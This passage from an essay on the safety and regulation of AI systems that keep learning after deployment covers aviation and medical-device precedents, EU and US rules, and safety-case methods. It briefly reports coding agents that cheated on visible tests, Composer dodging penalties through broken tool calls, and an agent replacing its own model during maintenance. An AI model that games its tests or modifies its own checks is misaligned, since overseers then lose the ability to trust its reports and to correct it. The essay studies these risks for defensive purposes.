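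Vaid then put agents into teams of 4 or 16 that shared a file listing the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether it had been accepted. In the first round the file was empty, yet 33% of agents cheated (133 of 408). A further experiment traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents got the same sentence and an empty file, 44% cheated (30 of 68), several times the rate without the sentence.

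From the second round on, the shared file could work much like a learner's history. Each agent could see in it what its teammates had submitted and which code had been accepted, and acceptance is a kind of reward. Engineers can read such a file, delete the bad entries and start again, which is far easier than finding and undoing a harmful change among billions of weights. But they have to know that the file can change how the agents behave. If a lab tests a model with an empty memory and then lets thousands of copies share one, the policy can still change even though the weights are fixed.

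## Aircraft and medical devices: how regulators treat products that keep learning

Cursor and the large labs decide for themselves when a new model is ready, but the maker of an aircraft or a medical device usually needs a regulator's approval first. That approval normally covers one design, so it is poorly suited to a product that keeps changing itself afterwards. Aviation has dealt with this problem since at least the 1960s, when test pilots flew aircraft with self-adjusting controllers.

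### The X-15's self-adjusting controller

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US military flew to the edge of space. Near the top of a flight, the air was so thin that the movable surfaces on its tail had almost no effect, but they quickly became powerful again on the way down. Fixed control settings that suited one part of the flight would have been too weak or too violent in another.

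The third X-15 therefore carried the MH-96, a Honeywell controller that changed its own gains. A gain sets how far the controller moves a surface to correct a given error. In simplified form:

response = gain × surface effectiveness

If the surfaces become five times as effective, the gain must fall to a fifth of its old value to keep the response the same. The MH-96 found a suitable gain by raising it until the surfaces began to tremble slightly, a sign that it was near the highest usable value, and lowering it when the trembling grew too strong.

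The MH-96 changed its control rule in flight, based on the results of its own actions. It was still much simpler than an online-learning agent, because it had no reward to maximise and built up no long record of past flights.

On 15 November 1967, the third X-15 broke up during its descent and killed its pilot, Michael Adams. The accident began with an electrical disturbance during the climb, not with the adaptive controller. The disturbance made the aircraft harder to control and added to Adams's workload. The aircraft then drifted off its heading. Investigators concluded that Adams had probably misread an instrument that could show either roll or sideslip, so his corrections made the error worse. They also thought he might have had vertigo. The aircraft re-entered the atmosphere pointing the wrong way and went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound.

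Adams recovered from the spin but entered a steep upside-down dive. The MH-96 then began a sustained oscillation that prevented it from lowering its gain as the air thickened and the control surfaces grew more effective. The aircraft pitched up and down more and more violently until it broke apart.

We cannot know whether Adams would have survived if the controller had reduced its gain properly, because he had already lost a lot of height by then. But the failure shows a weakness in self-adjustment. The controller relied on one signal, the trembling of the surfaces, to determine when to reduce its gain, and its response to that signal failed in conditions far from those of a normal descent. More than 60 earlier flights of the same aircraft had not revealed how dangerous the fault could be.

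### A neural network on an F-15

In the 2000s, NASA tested a neural network that learned in flight on a modified F-15 fighter, to help a pilot control a damaged aircraft. A conventional controller calculated the commands, and the network added corrections. The network adjusted its weights as it compared the aircraft's motion with the motion the pilot's inputs should have produced.

NASA flew the network only within a restricted range of speeds and altitudes. The researchers simulated damage in software, for example by holding one of the tail surfaces still, so the pilot could end it at once. Either the pilot or an automatic monitor could switch back to the aircraft's standard controller.

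The monitor included a floating limiter, which confined the network's correction to a moving window. Suppose the window starts centred on zero, extends two units either side of its centre, and can move by half a unit per second. A correction of one unit passes unchanged. If the correction jumps to ten, the limiter passes two, then moves the window gradually towards ten. If the network's correction stays outside the window for too long, the monitor disconnects the network. This allows gradual learning but blocks sudden jumps, and engineers don't need to know which weights the network will learn. The triggers for Mao's load balancer worked on a similar principle, but they monitored the state of the system rather than the learner's output.

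Pilots then tried to fly in formation while the tail surface was held still, both with and without learning. Learning generally improved the aircraft's pitch response, but the aircraft also tended to oscillate in roll as the pilots' corrections and its movements reinforced each other. The network had changed how the aircraft responded while the pilot was also adapting to it.

These flights are good evidence that engineers can test a learner in the air without giving it full control of the aircraft. They provide little evidence that such a learner would be safe in airline service, where the damage would be real and the pilot might have no sound controller to return to. The limiter could stop the network from doing something drastic, but it couldn't ensure that the corrections it allowed would help.

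### The FAA's distinction between learned and learning AI

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains how it intends to deal with machine learning in aircraft in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024. The roadmap distinguishes learned AI, which is static once in use, as a frozen policy is, from learning AI, which keeps changing in the operating environment.

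For learned AI, the designer does the safety work before release and monitors the system in service. The designer may train a new version on recorded flight data, but each version has to go through safety assurance. The FAA acknowledges that this limits how often a designer can update the system, and wants assurance methods that are "sufficient and proportional" for a revision. A small change might therefore need less evidence than a new product, although the FAA's roadmap doesn't specify how much less.

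Nobody can approve each version of a learning AI in this way, so the assurance strategy "will need to address the learning itself". The FAA says safety work could focus on either the learning process or the environment in which the system operates. It suggests that learning systems may need new regulations, such as requirements for active performance monitoring or recurrent certification. It also warns that a system could learn something inaccurate, or something true only in unusual conditions, and gradually become less safe than it was when approved.

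The FAA gives this work a lower priority. It expected learning AI to stay at the "discovery" stage for more than three years, and none of the roadmap's dated milestones specifically covers learning AI. By comparison, the FAA thought internationally agreed methods for highly critical learned AI might be possible in three to five years.

Even a frozen neural network is hard to certify by the usual methods. Aviation engineers normally trace each line of software to a written requirement, but a network's behavior comes from thousands of weights that nobody wrote individually. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes another problem. Software testers often measure how much of a program their tests have exercised, but every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can score 100% and provide almost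 no assurance. Regulators who are still working out how to judge a fixed network have good reason to postpone judging one that keeps changing.

The FAA is gaining experience through small projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and the avionics company Collins Aerospace, describe a Collins program that recommends a cruising altitude. It uses a compact neural network in place of a slower calculation. The pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation, so a bad one should do little harm. Collins submitted a description of the network, its training data and its test results, and agreed with the FAA on what evidence would show compliance. All of that evidence concerns a fixed network. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect the FAA's first approvals to be limited to models that don't update after deployment.

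The roadmap also holds designers responsible for their systems' behavior, because software can't be accountable. This principle is harder to apply to a system that keeps learning. Investigators can ask why the designer's tests missed a frozen network's bad recommendation, but if the network learned the behavior after deployment, they have to ask whether the designer should have foreseen that it could.

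The FAA calls the roadmap a living document and labels the 2024 edition Version I. Bezzecchi and colleagues' later comparison still uses that edition.

### Europe's rule that the model is frozen at approval

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has taken a similar position and spelled it out in more detail. Its documents differ in legal weight:

| Document | Status | Learning in operation |
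|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 02, March 2024 | Guidance for applicants | Outside its scope |
| Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, November 2025 | Proposed detailed specifications | Not permitted in certified environments, according to EASA |
| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03, June 2026 | Draft for comment | EASA's announcement doesn't mention it |

Issue 02 of EASA's guidance covers models that are "frozen" at the time of approval and excludes online learning, which it defines as continuous updating of a model's parameters from data acquired during operation. Applicants therefore can't use the guidance to show that a system that keeps learning in operation is acceptable, though the exclusion is not necessarily a ban.

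EASA was more definite about the 2025 proposal, telling the trade publisher Halldale that continuous or online learning during operations was "not permitted in certified environments". According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA expects learning to happen offline and updates to go through controlled, documented changes. Monitoring in service is supposed to detect falling performance, but people then have to decide what to change.

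Much of the evidence Issue 02 asks for depends on a fixed model. The applicant should keep test data separate from training data, measure the trained model's performance on the test data, and check that converting the model to run on the aircraft's computer hasn't harmed it.

Two of EASA's objectives could be more useful for a learner because they concern the training process. One is to provide evidence that training is reproducible. The other is to analyze the learning algorithm's stability, meaning that small changes in the training data shouldn't produce a very different model. The headline learner would do badly on stability early on, since a few lucky clicks could reverse its choice.

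However, stability doesn't guarantee safety. A learner could produce the same bad policy from many slightly different datasets. It could also be stable on the data that engineers used for the analysis but unstable on data that its own later choices generated.

EASA also limits where even frozen models can be used. Aviation engineers assign each component an assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it has no effect on safety. Under Issue 02, EASA would initially refuse machine learning at levels A and B. For models trained without labelled examples, it would accept only level D. A designer can't avoid these limits by putting the model inside a larger system and claiming a lower level for the model alone.

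### Reinforcement learning before approval

EASA's Issue 02 excluded reinforcement learning and online learning as separate items. The proposed Issue 03 adds guidance on reinforcement learning and on automation that operates with a remote human or none at all, according to EASA (2026). The move towards reinforcement learning is not permission for systems to learn in flight. Comments on the proposal were due by 12 August 2026.

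Reinforcement learning is a way of training that can finish before a manufacturer applies for approval. For example, it could train a taxiing program on a million simulated runways, rewarding the program for staying on the centre line, then freeze it. The aircraft would carry a policy that was learned by trial and error but no longer changed. Conversely, a program that kept updating its prediction of fuel use from each flight's readings would learn in operation without reinforcement learning.

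Guidance on reinforcement learning could still help with a future system that learns in operation, because the guidance has to cover rewards, simulated environments and policies whose actions affect later situations. But approval for the frozen taxiing program would not allow a company to keep training it on real runways.

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggested questions for regulators to ask applicants. Several concern what happens after deployment, such as how an operator would detect data drift or unexpected behavior. These questions make sense for a frozen model too. For a model that keeps learning, regulators would also have to ask how an operator would distinguish useful adaptation from the beginning of a failure, which is a harder question.

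### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers get approval for some future changes in advance. Otherwise, a manufacturer that retrains its software may have to submit a new application whenever the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve plans for such changes, and the agency issued final guidance for AI-enabled software two years later.

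A predetermined change control plan has three parts. Take an invented program that looks for an irregular heartbeat in recordings from a chest patch:

- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make. It might plan to retrain the program on more recordings and support a second model of patch, while keeping the same medical purpose.
- **Modification protocol.** The manufacturer explains how it will collect data, retrain the program, test the result and release it. It sets the pass marks in advance, for example that the new version must detect at least 90% of irregular heartbeats.
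- **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer sets out the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and how the protocol controls the risks. Supporting a new patch might help more patients but introduce a new kind of electrical noise.

The FDA reviews the plan as part of the device application. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application if it follows the protocol and each change passes. If a retrained version detects only 88%, the manufacturer has to keep the old one. Extending the program to diagnose heart failure as well would be outside the plan.

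Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, was an early example. The software helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound pictures of the heart by telling them how to move the probe. The FDA requires this type of device to have a protocol for future changes. The protocol must specify the size at which a change in the technical specifications could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It must also set out the measures, pass marks and methods for testing changes within the protocol's scope.

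The manufacturer could therefore improve the software's guidance algorithm within those limits without applying again, as long as the new version passed the agreed tests. It couldn't use the plan to go beyond them, such as by turning the software into a tool for an unrelated diagnosis. The public conditions describe what the protocol must contain but don't give Caption's pass marks, so an outsider can't judge how much freedom the company had.

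The FDA's guidance also allows for automatic changes and for changes that differ between hospitals or patients, so a plan could in principle cover a device that retrains itself. The manufacturer would still have to explain how it would test the changes and prevent bad ones from reaching patients. That is much easier if a person releases a few new versions a year.

### Has the FDA authorised a device that keeps learning?

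In 2019, the FDA said that the AI software it had authorised typically used "locked" algorithms, which give the same output for the same input until the manufacturer changes them. There seems to be no publicly documented case since then of the FDA authorising a device that continuously retrains a model shared between patients and uses each new version without testing it.

Some authorised devices do adapt to an individual, though. The iLet, an automated insulin system that the FDA cleared in 2023, starts with the user's body weight and then adjusts its dosing based on their glucose readings. The results of earlier doses therefore affect later ones, and a serious mistake could be dangerous.

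The iLet is therefore a counterexample to the claim that regulators never allow a device to adapt after release. It is more like the MH-96 than Composer, because the manufacturer designs the adjustment rule and the device uses it to fit dosing to its user. One person's readings don't retrain a general model that doses everyone else. The FDA could judge the rule before clearance, including how it behaves when someone starts with unsuitable settings.

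This separation limits the damage from bad data, but it doesn't protect the person whose readings are wrong. The iLet also can't use data from earlier users to help a new one, as Oralytics can. The safety case for a learner that pooled data would need evidence that a mistake learned from one group couldn't harm another.

### The EU AI Act's exception for planned changes

The EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, mentions continued learning directly. The two provisions that matter most apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk.

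Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it learns from later. Providers must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible and mitigate any loops that remain. Suppose a hospital program recommends follow-up scans and learns from their results. If it wrongly decides that younger patients rarely have a disease, it will recommend fewer scans for them, and doctors will find fewer cases. The new data will appear to confirm the mistake. Exploration could break the loop, but it would mean scanning some patients whom the program considers low-risk.

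Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system that has been substantially modified normally needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. Changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the system will continue to comply.

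This is similar to the FDA's plan, but the Act gives much less detail on what makes a description of future changes adequate. "The model will improve as it receives more data" describes almost any learner, so it rules out almost nothing. A useful description would specify which parts of the system can change, how far its performance may move and what happens if it moves further. It is hard to know how strict assessors will be until they have dealt with real cases.

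As adopted, the EU AI Act applied most rules for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, respectively. Companies can check the current consolidated text for the dates in force before planning around them.

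The Act mostly leaves aircraft to aviation law, but its Article 108 requires future aviation rules to take account of the Act's main technical requirements. EASA wrote its 2025 proposal in response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which includes Article 15's duty to control feedback loops but not Article 43's exception for planned changes. EASA can deal with the most direct kind of loop by keeping models frozen in service, although a manufacturer that retrains on flight data still has to check for loops between versions.

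### Approving versions or approving a procedure

The FAA and FDA approaches are similar in that neither lets an untested policy reach users. Under the FAA's approach to learned AI, a new version needs its own safety assurance. Under an FDA-approved plan, the manufacturer can release a new version without asking again, but must first test it against release criteria the FDA has already approved. The manufacturer is still retraining in batches, with less regulatory paperwork for each release.

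A plan of this kind mainly saves time on applications, and the manufacturer still needs time to collect evidence. Suppose the heartbeat program detects 93% of irregular heartbeats in a test, and the protocol requires the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be above 90%. On the usual bell-curve calculation, the manufacturer needs about 280 recordings with an irregular heartbeat. If one patient in a hundred has the condition, it must record about 28,000 patients. Reusing the same recordings for every update would require fewer patients, but the manufacturer could gradually select versions that happen to suit those recordings. To avoid this, a program that updated daily would need about 28,000 new patients a day.

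When a regulator approves a procedure, it also transfers some judgement to the manufacturer, which has a commercial interest in passing. Fixed pass marks help because the company can't lower them after a disappointing result, but not if the test measures the wrong thing, as OpenAI's A/B test did for GPT-4o. A regulator that reviews each version could notice something nobody thought to test, though only if its reviewers look beyond the agreed measures.

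The best approach probably depends on how quickly conditions change and how bad a mistake would be. A new ultrasound probe or a different group of patients can make a medical program that no longer learns less accurate, so slow approval of updates can harm patients. Aviation regulators' caution is easier to justify, at least for functions that affect control of the aircraft, because designers can define the expected operating conditions quite precisely and one faulty update could reach a whole fleet.

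Neither approach yet covers an agent that deploys newly learned policies without testing them first. The closest precedent is the FDA's clearance of the iLet, which adapts insulin doses to its user under a fixed rule. The Oralytics trial also preregistered a fixed learning rule, but an unnecessary phone prompt is much less risky than a wrong dose.

The FAA raises an awkward question about relying on a backup to provide those limits. If the backup can guarantee safe performance, why not use it all the time? One good answer is that the backup is adequate but the learner performs better. That answer works for a load balancer but less well for a damaged F-15. The F-15's backup is the standard controller, which was designed for an undamaged aircraft and might not be safe in the conditions where the pilot would need the learner most.

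## A safety case for an agent that learns in production

There is no clear regulatory route for an agent that uses untested policies, so its developer has to build much of the safety argument from scratch. The best place to start is with earlier systems.

| System | What learning changes | Update interval | Limits on actions | Tests before release | Fallback | Delay of reward | Cost of a bad decision |
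|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's bidder | Numbers in a formula | None while live | The formula's fixed form | Week-long A/B test | The old numbers | Days | Wasted advertising money |
| GPT-4o update | Model weights | About ten weeks | Few | Evaluations, expert testers, A/B test | Previous version, within about a day | Seconds for a rating, much longer for harm | Harmful advice |
| Yahoo's news learners | Estimated click rates | Minutes | About 20 articles chosen by editors | None per update | None described | Seconds | A dull article |
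| Simulated load balancer | Choice of server and timeout | Continual | Ten servers, seven timeouts | None per update | Shortest queue | Milliseconds | A slow response |
| Lyft's matcher | Value of a driver at each place and time | Seconds | Optimiser and filters | A month of switchbacks, none per update | No automatic one described | Minutes to hours | A long wait or lost fare |
| Oralytics | A few shared coefficients | Weekly | Prompt or no prompt | Simulations and a pilot, none per update | Saved schedule or coin flip | Hours | An unwanted prompt |
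| Cursor's Composer | All model weights | About five hours | Whatever its coding tools allow | Benchmarks for every version | None described | About an hour, or months for a security flaw | An undone edit or a security flaw |
| NASA's F-15 | Corrections to a controller | Continual | A slowly moving window | None per update | Standard controller | Under a second | Loss of the aircraft |

Tay is missing because Microsoft never explained what changed when it learned.

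Yahoo's learners, the load balancer, Lyft's matcher, Oralytics and the F-15 all deploy new policies without testing each one. In all five, the learner picks from a short list or adjusts one part of a program that engineers designed. GPT-4o and Composer can write almost anything, and both had a release gate. None of the eight systems combines free-form actions with untested updates.

### Why testing every version doesn't scale

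Suppose a company wants to show that a version fails in no more than 1 decision in 10,000. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the company needs

(1 − 1/10,000)^n = 0.05

which gives n ≈ 30,000. If one trial fails, the company needs about 47,000.

Cursor's five-hour cycle allows 4.8 versions a day, so testing each one to this standard would take about 144,000 failure-free trials daily. DiDi's dispatcher, which updates every ten seconds, would need about 260 million.

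Some companies could afford 144,000 trials if a computer judged the results. At an assumed ten cents each, the trials would cost $14,400 a day. But if a skilled person needed ten minutes to judge each one, the company would need 3,000 reviewers working eight hours a day. The standard also isn't especially strict, since an agent that makes a million decisions a day could meet it and still fail 100 times daily.

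A new version usually differs little from the last one, so most of the old evidence probably still applies. But to rely on that evidence, the company has to show how much an update can change the agent's behavior, which depends on the learner. The safety case therefore has to cover the learner and its limits as well as any versions the company tests.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) make a similar argument in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* about agents that can rewrite their own learning procedures. They point out that tests of the current policy don't show whether people will still be able to correct the agent after it has changed itself. An ordinary online-learning agent is an easier case, because its learning procedure stays fixed and engineers can inspect it.

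### Safety cases that change in operation

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015) proposed continually updating a safety case while the system is in use. This is more pressing when the system learns, because, as *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) warns, online learning can invalidate a previously accepted safety case.

Safety engineers have traditionally disliked frequent changes to a safety argument. In their view, as summarised in *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023), an argument that has to be updated because of what happens in operation was invalid to begin with. This criticism is fair when the argument simply calls a particular policy safe, but it has less force when the argument specified in advance which facts might change and what would happen then. For example, the claim "queues stay short while traffic is within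 the servers' capacity" is still true when traffic exceeds capacity, but it no longer applies, so the system needs a way to detect when that happens.

One approach leaves part of the safety argument blank until the system is running. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) describes an underwater vehicle that chooses which of its sensors to use and how fast to travel. Software checks the chosen settings against three requirements, and the result completes the argument for those settings. The check is in effect a release gate that operates while the vehicle is at sea. This works because the vehicle has only a few settings and engineers have a mathematical model to check them against, whereas a large neural network has a great many weights and no such model.

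Another approach ties claims to live measurements called safety performance indicators, such as the share of traffic cones that a car's camera misses. Each indicator has a threshold, and a measurement that crosses its threshold casts doubt on the claim it supports. The UL 4600 standard for autonomous products requires manufacturers to keep checking the safety case this way, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024).

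Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, turn such measurements into a level of confidence. With r successes and s failures, they calculate

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

In tests before release, the cone detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. During operation, confidence rises gradually while the indicator stays within its threshold. If the indicator crosses the threshold, some of the belief immediately moves to disbelief.

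Ordinary statistical updating would react much more slowly. After 10,000 successes, one failure lowers the estimated success rate only from 99.99% to 99.98%. The immediate penalty makes even more sense for an agent that learns, because most of those successes would have come from policies it no longer uses. But Herd and Heinemann demonstrated the method in a driving simulator, with a detector that didn't learn. We don't yet know how large the penalty should be for a changing policy.

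Someone also has to repair the argument after an alarm. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitors that reopen a claim when an assumption fails or confidence drops too low. After an update, engineers would sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and decide which evidence to renew first based on its cost and importance to safety. The paper's example is a robot that inspects a nuclear storage site. So far, Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part that engineers use before deployment.

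*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes the template that comes closest to fitting a live learner. The template's main claim is that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The supporting argument has four parts: a controlled process for updating and rolling back, a comparison with the previous version, live indicators that stay within preset limits, and a record of who approved the change.

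The comparison requires "no statistically significant degradation", which a small test can easily satisfy. With 1,000 trials of each version, a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 1.5% would usually not be significant, so a 50% increase in failures could pass. Another template by Lee and colleagues suggests a better test, in which the developer has to show that any difference is smaller than a stated margin. The case study for the templates is a government system for assessing tenders, which doesn't learn from its decisions.

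Any of these methods could become a paperwork exercise. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises safety cases for advanced AI that only justify a release after developers have finished building the system. It calls a document that merely confirms a decision "paper safety". It argues that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because test aircraft don't crash. For an agent that learns in production, the most important decisions include what it may do and what its reward measures, and engineers make both before the first test.

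Dynamic safety cases have rarely been applied so far, according to *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, a paper about robots that work alongside people. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025) found it challenging to construct any safety case for reinforcement learning, and tried out a framework for it on three small-drone applications.

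### An argument in six claims

None of these proposals sets out a complete safety case for an agent that uses each new policy without testing it first. The six claims below combine parts of the proposals with safeguards from the live systems. This combination is not an established standard, and the numbers in the examples are invented.

They support the conclusion that, under stated conditions, the learner will cause no more than a stated amount of harm in a month, and that freezing it would not be safer.

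### Permitted actions can do only limited harm

Engineers list what the agent may do, work out the worst credible result of each action, and check that the agent can't do anything else. An editor's list of headlines and Lyft's filters on possible matches both limit an agent's choices in this way.

The limit can be a hard block or take effect gradually. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, Cao, Zhao and Hovakimyan (2026) built a policy that shifts smoothly from pursuing reward to protecting the system as risk rises. They tested it in simulations and on a physical cart balancing a pole. The smooth shift avoids sudden interventions, which can disrupt learning. A hard block is probably better for a safety case, because an engineer can check it without knowing what the agent has learned.

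Small harms can add up, however. One poor match delays a rider by a few minutes, but thousands could leave a suburb without drivers. Tighter limits would reduce this risk but also make the agent less useful. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025) points out that safety limits restrict both an agent's exploration and its use of what it already knows.

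The company therefore needs a separate limit on total harm. It can also start the agent with a narrow set of actions and widen that set as evidence accumulates, testing each expansion as it would a new release.

### Updates stay inside a tested range

If the learner controls only one number, engineers can limit it to a range and test the system at both ends. Testing every combination of extremes quickly becomes impossible as the learner controls more numbers. A ride-hailing learner that sets one number for each of 1,000 map squares has 2^1000 combinations of highest and lowest values.

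*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) restricts learning to combinations of weights that are proved safe in advance, without testing them one by one. The method starts with a safe neural-network policy and a list of every situation in which some action is unsafe. It calculates a range for each of the network's weights and proves that the policy chooses a safe action in every listed situation as long as all the weights stay within their ranges. After each update, it moves any weight that has left its range back to the nearest permitted value.

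The test used a small grid representing a frozen lake with holes. Two agents, one trained with the restrictions and one without, learned one layout and then adapted to another, which both solved in every run. When returned to the original layout, the unrestricted agent avoided the holes in only one of ten runs and never reached the goal. The restricted agent avoided the holes in all ten runs and reached the goal in nine.

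The guarantee covers only the original layout, so it wouldn't stop the agent from falling into a new hole. It also assumes that the agent always takes the action it rates highest, which rules out exploration. An engineer could still allow exploration by limiting random choices to actions already known to be safe. The method needs a complete list of dangerous situations, which is realistic for a grid or perhaps a simple machine, but a large language model would still need a release gate.

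### The learner copes with recorded and corrupted data

Engineers can run the learner many times on recorded data and examine the worst runs as well as the average. They should then corrupt the data on purpose. Behdin and colleagues recommend perturbing rewards, skewing observations and simulating gradual change during development, because a system that can't handle artificial changes will struggle with real ones. Other useful tests include duplicating an hour of records, adding a burst of fake clicks, and blanking an identifier, which happened by accident with Microsoft's support bot.

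Good test results don't prove that the learner will behave well after release, because engineers can test only the faults they think of, and a log contains no evidence about situations it didn't record. The tests are more useful for finding how large a fault must be before the monitors catch it. Suppose engineers reverse a growing share of the rewards, so that successes count as failures and vice versa. If the harm exceeds its limit when they reverse 3% but the alarm goes off only at 5%, they have learned, without hurting anyone, that the monitor isn't sensitive enough.

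### The reward can be trusted

A bad reward can undermine any test that relies on the same measure, as GPT-4o's A/B test showed. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), which adapts an existing safety-case method to reinforcement learning, notes that the reward also influences what an agent explores and therefore what data it collects. If a faulty reward steers the agent away from certain actions, the records may never reveal the mistake.

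The company needs at least one measure of success that the learner never trains on. For a coding agent, this could be a security review of a random sample of accepted edits. Engineers should also look for ways the agent could avoid a penalty without doing the work, as Composer did by making broken tool calls.

A measure kept out of training can still become unreliable over time if the company releases only versions that score well on it, because selection will gradually favour versions that exploit its errors. A measure used only for audits is safer because it doesn't influence training or releases. But even a clean audit shows only that the reward has been a good guide so far. Behdin and colleagues limit their case for continual learning to rewards that can be trusted, and acknowledge that a deteriorating sensor could corrupt the learning signal.

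### Decline is reversed before harm exceeds a budget

A harm budget is the most harm the company will accept over a given period. The harm from one fault is

harm per hour × (hours to notice + hours to switch to the fallback + hours of after-effects)

Suppose a ride-hailing company gets 20,000 requests an hour. The learner handles 90% of them, and an older matcher handles the rest for comparison. The company allows at most 12,000 extra minutes of waiting a month. If the learner develops a fault, switching everyone to the older matcher takes five minutes. The fault's effects then fade evenly over two hours, which does as much harm as one more hour of the fault.

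A bad update adds three minutes to 10% of the learner's pickups:

18,000 × 0.10 × 3 = 5,400 minutes per hour

If the company notices within half an hour, the total is 5,400 × (0.5 + 0.08 + 1), or about 8,600 minutes. The budget covers one such fault a month, but not two.

Suppose a different fault adds three minutes to only 1% of pickups, all in one district. It does a tenth as much harm per hour and raises the learner's average pickup time by less than two seconds. If pickup times have a standard deviation of four minutes, the company would need about 77 hours of data for an 80% chance of detecting that change. If it instead compared the learner with the older matcher separately in each of 100 equal districts, it would need about two hours of data, even with a stricter threshold to allow for running 100 tests.

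| Fault | What the company monitors | Time to notice | Total extra waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of pickups | Overall average | 30 minutes | 8,600 minutes |
| 1% of pickups, one district | Overall average | 77 hours | 42,000 minutes |
| 1% of pickups, one district | Average in each district | 2 hours | 1,600 minutes |

If the company monitors only the overall average, the smaller fault does about five times as much damage as the larger one. Monitoring by district solves this if the company chooses groups that match the fault. The detection times are optimistic for ride-hailing because they assume the two matchers don't affect each other's riders.

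Counting harm is too slow a way to find out that a system has become less safe when a single failure would be a disaster. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) consider an aircraft that steers itself along a runway, with a target of no more than one sideways overrun per million taxi operations. They therefore also measure the safeguards, for example by counting how often a faulty vision system fails to disengage. They warn of "practical drift", in which operators loosen safeguards little by little and take the absence of accidents as proof that nothing is wrong. An agent that learns in production could similarly drift towards its limits, so its monitor should record how often the agent comes close to them.

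The monitors can also become unreliable. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a change in the incoming data can invalidate the tests used to set an alarm's threshold, even if it does not immediately make the system unsafe. Regularly testing the alarms with artificial faults would help show whether they still work.

Reversing a decline requires a fallback that works and an agent that still responds to correction. Wang and colleagues suggest giving the agent a fixed set of corrections and checking whether its behavior also improves on similar cases outside that set. In a small classification experiment, they kept training one model past a preset limit. Its accuracy stayed at about 92%, but the same corrections helped it about 12% less than they helped a model that had stopped at the limit. That difference was much smaller than the spread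 in the results, so the experiment is weak evidence that training past the limit makes a model harder to correct.

They also warn that a gate is useless if the agent can rewrite it. This matters especially for coding agents, since Irregular's experiments showed that one could replace its own model during routine maintenance. The monitor, the fallback and the controls for switching between them should be on systems the agent can't modify.

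### Freezing would not be safer

Behdin and colleagues say the goal is to make adaptation "safer than stagnation". In the ride-hailing example, the learner makes about 13 million matches a month. One large fault adds 8,600 minutes of waiting, an average of 0.04 seconds per match over a month. A frozen policy that made the average pickup even a tenth of a second slower would add more waiting in a month than that fault.

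The comparison's strong support for live learning depends on catching faults quickly and counting all waiting equally. It also compares the learner with a policy that is never replaced, whereas weekly retraining might avoid most of the bad updates with little loss of performance. The best evidence would be a live comparison of the learner, the fixed policy and weekly retraining, with harm measured separately from reward. No such comparison has been published for any of the live systems in the opening table.

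Behdin and colleagues add that continual learners could adapt to new safety rules without retraining from scratch. This is a weaker reason for learning in production, because an agent that learns a new rule from rewards may have to break it several times first, whereas an engineer can immediately remove a forbidden action from the permitted list.

### Ride matching, coding and general assistance

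The argument works much better for some products than for others:

| Claim | Ride matching | Coding agent | General assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions do limited harm | Mostly | Only if it can't release code itself | No |
| Updates stay in a tested range | Possible with caps on driver values | Needs a gate for each version | Too many abilities to test often |
| Copes with corrupted data | Partly testable in simulation | Testable on tasks, less so on users' reactions | Weak evidence |
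| Reward can be trusted | Mostly, with checks on who waits longest | For faults users notice quickly | No, people may reward flattery |
| Decline is reversed in time | Within hours, with local monitoring | Not for hidden security flaws | Not for harm to groups nobody is monitoring |
| Freezing is no safer | Plausible | Unproven | Doubtful |

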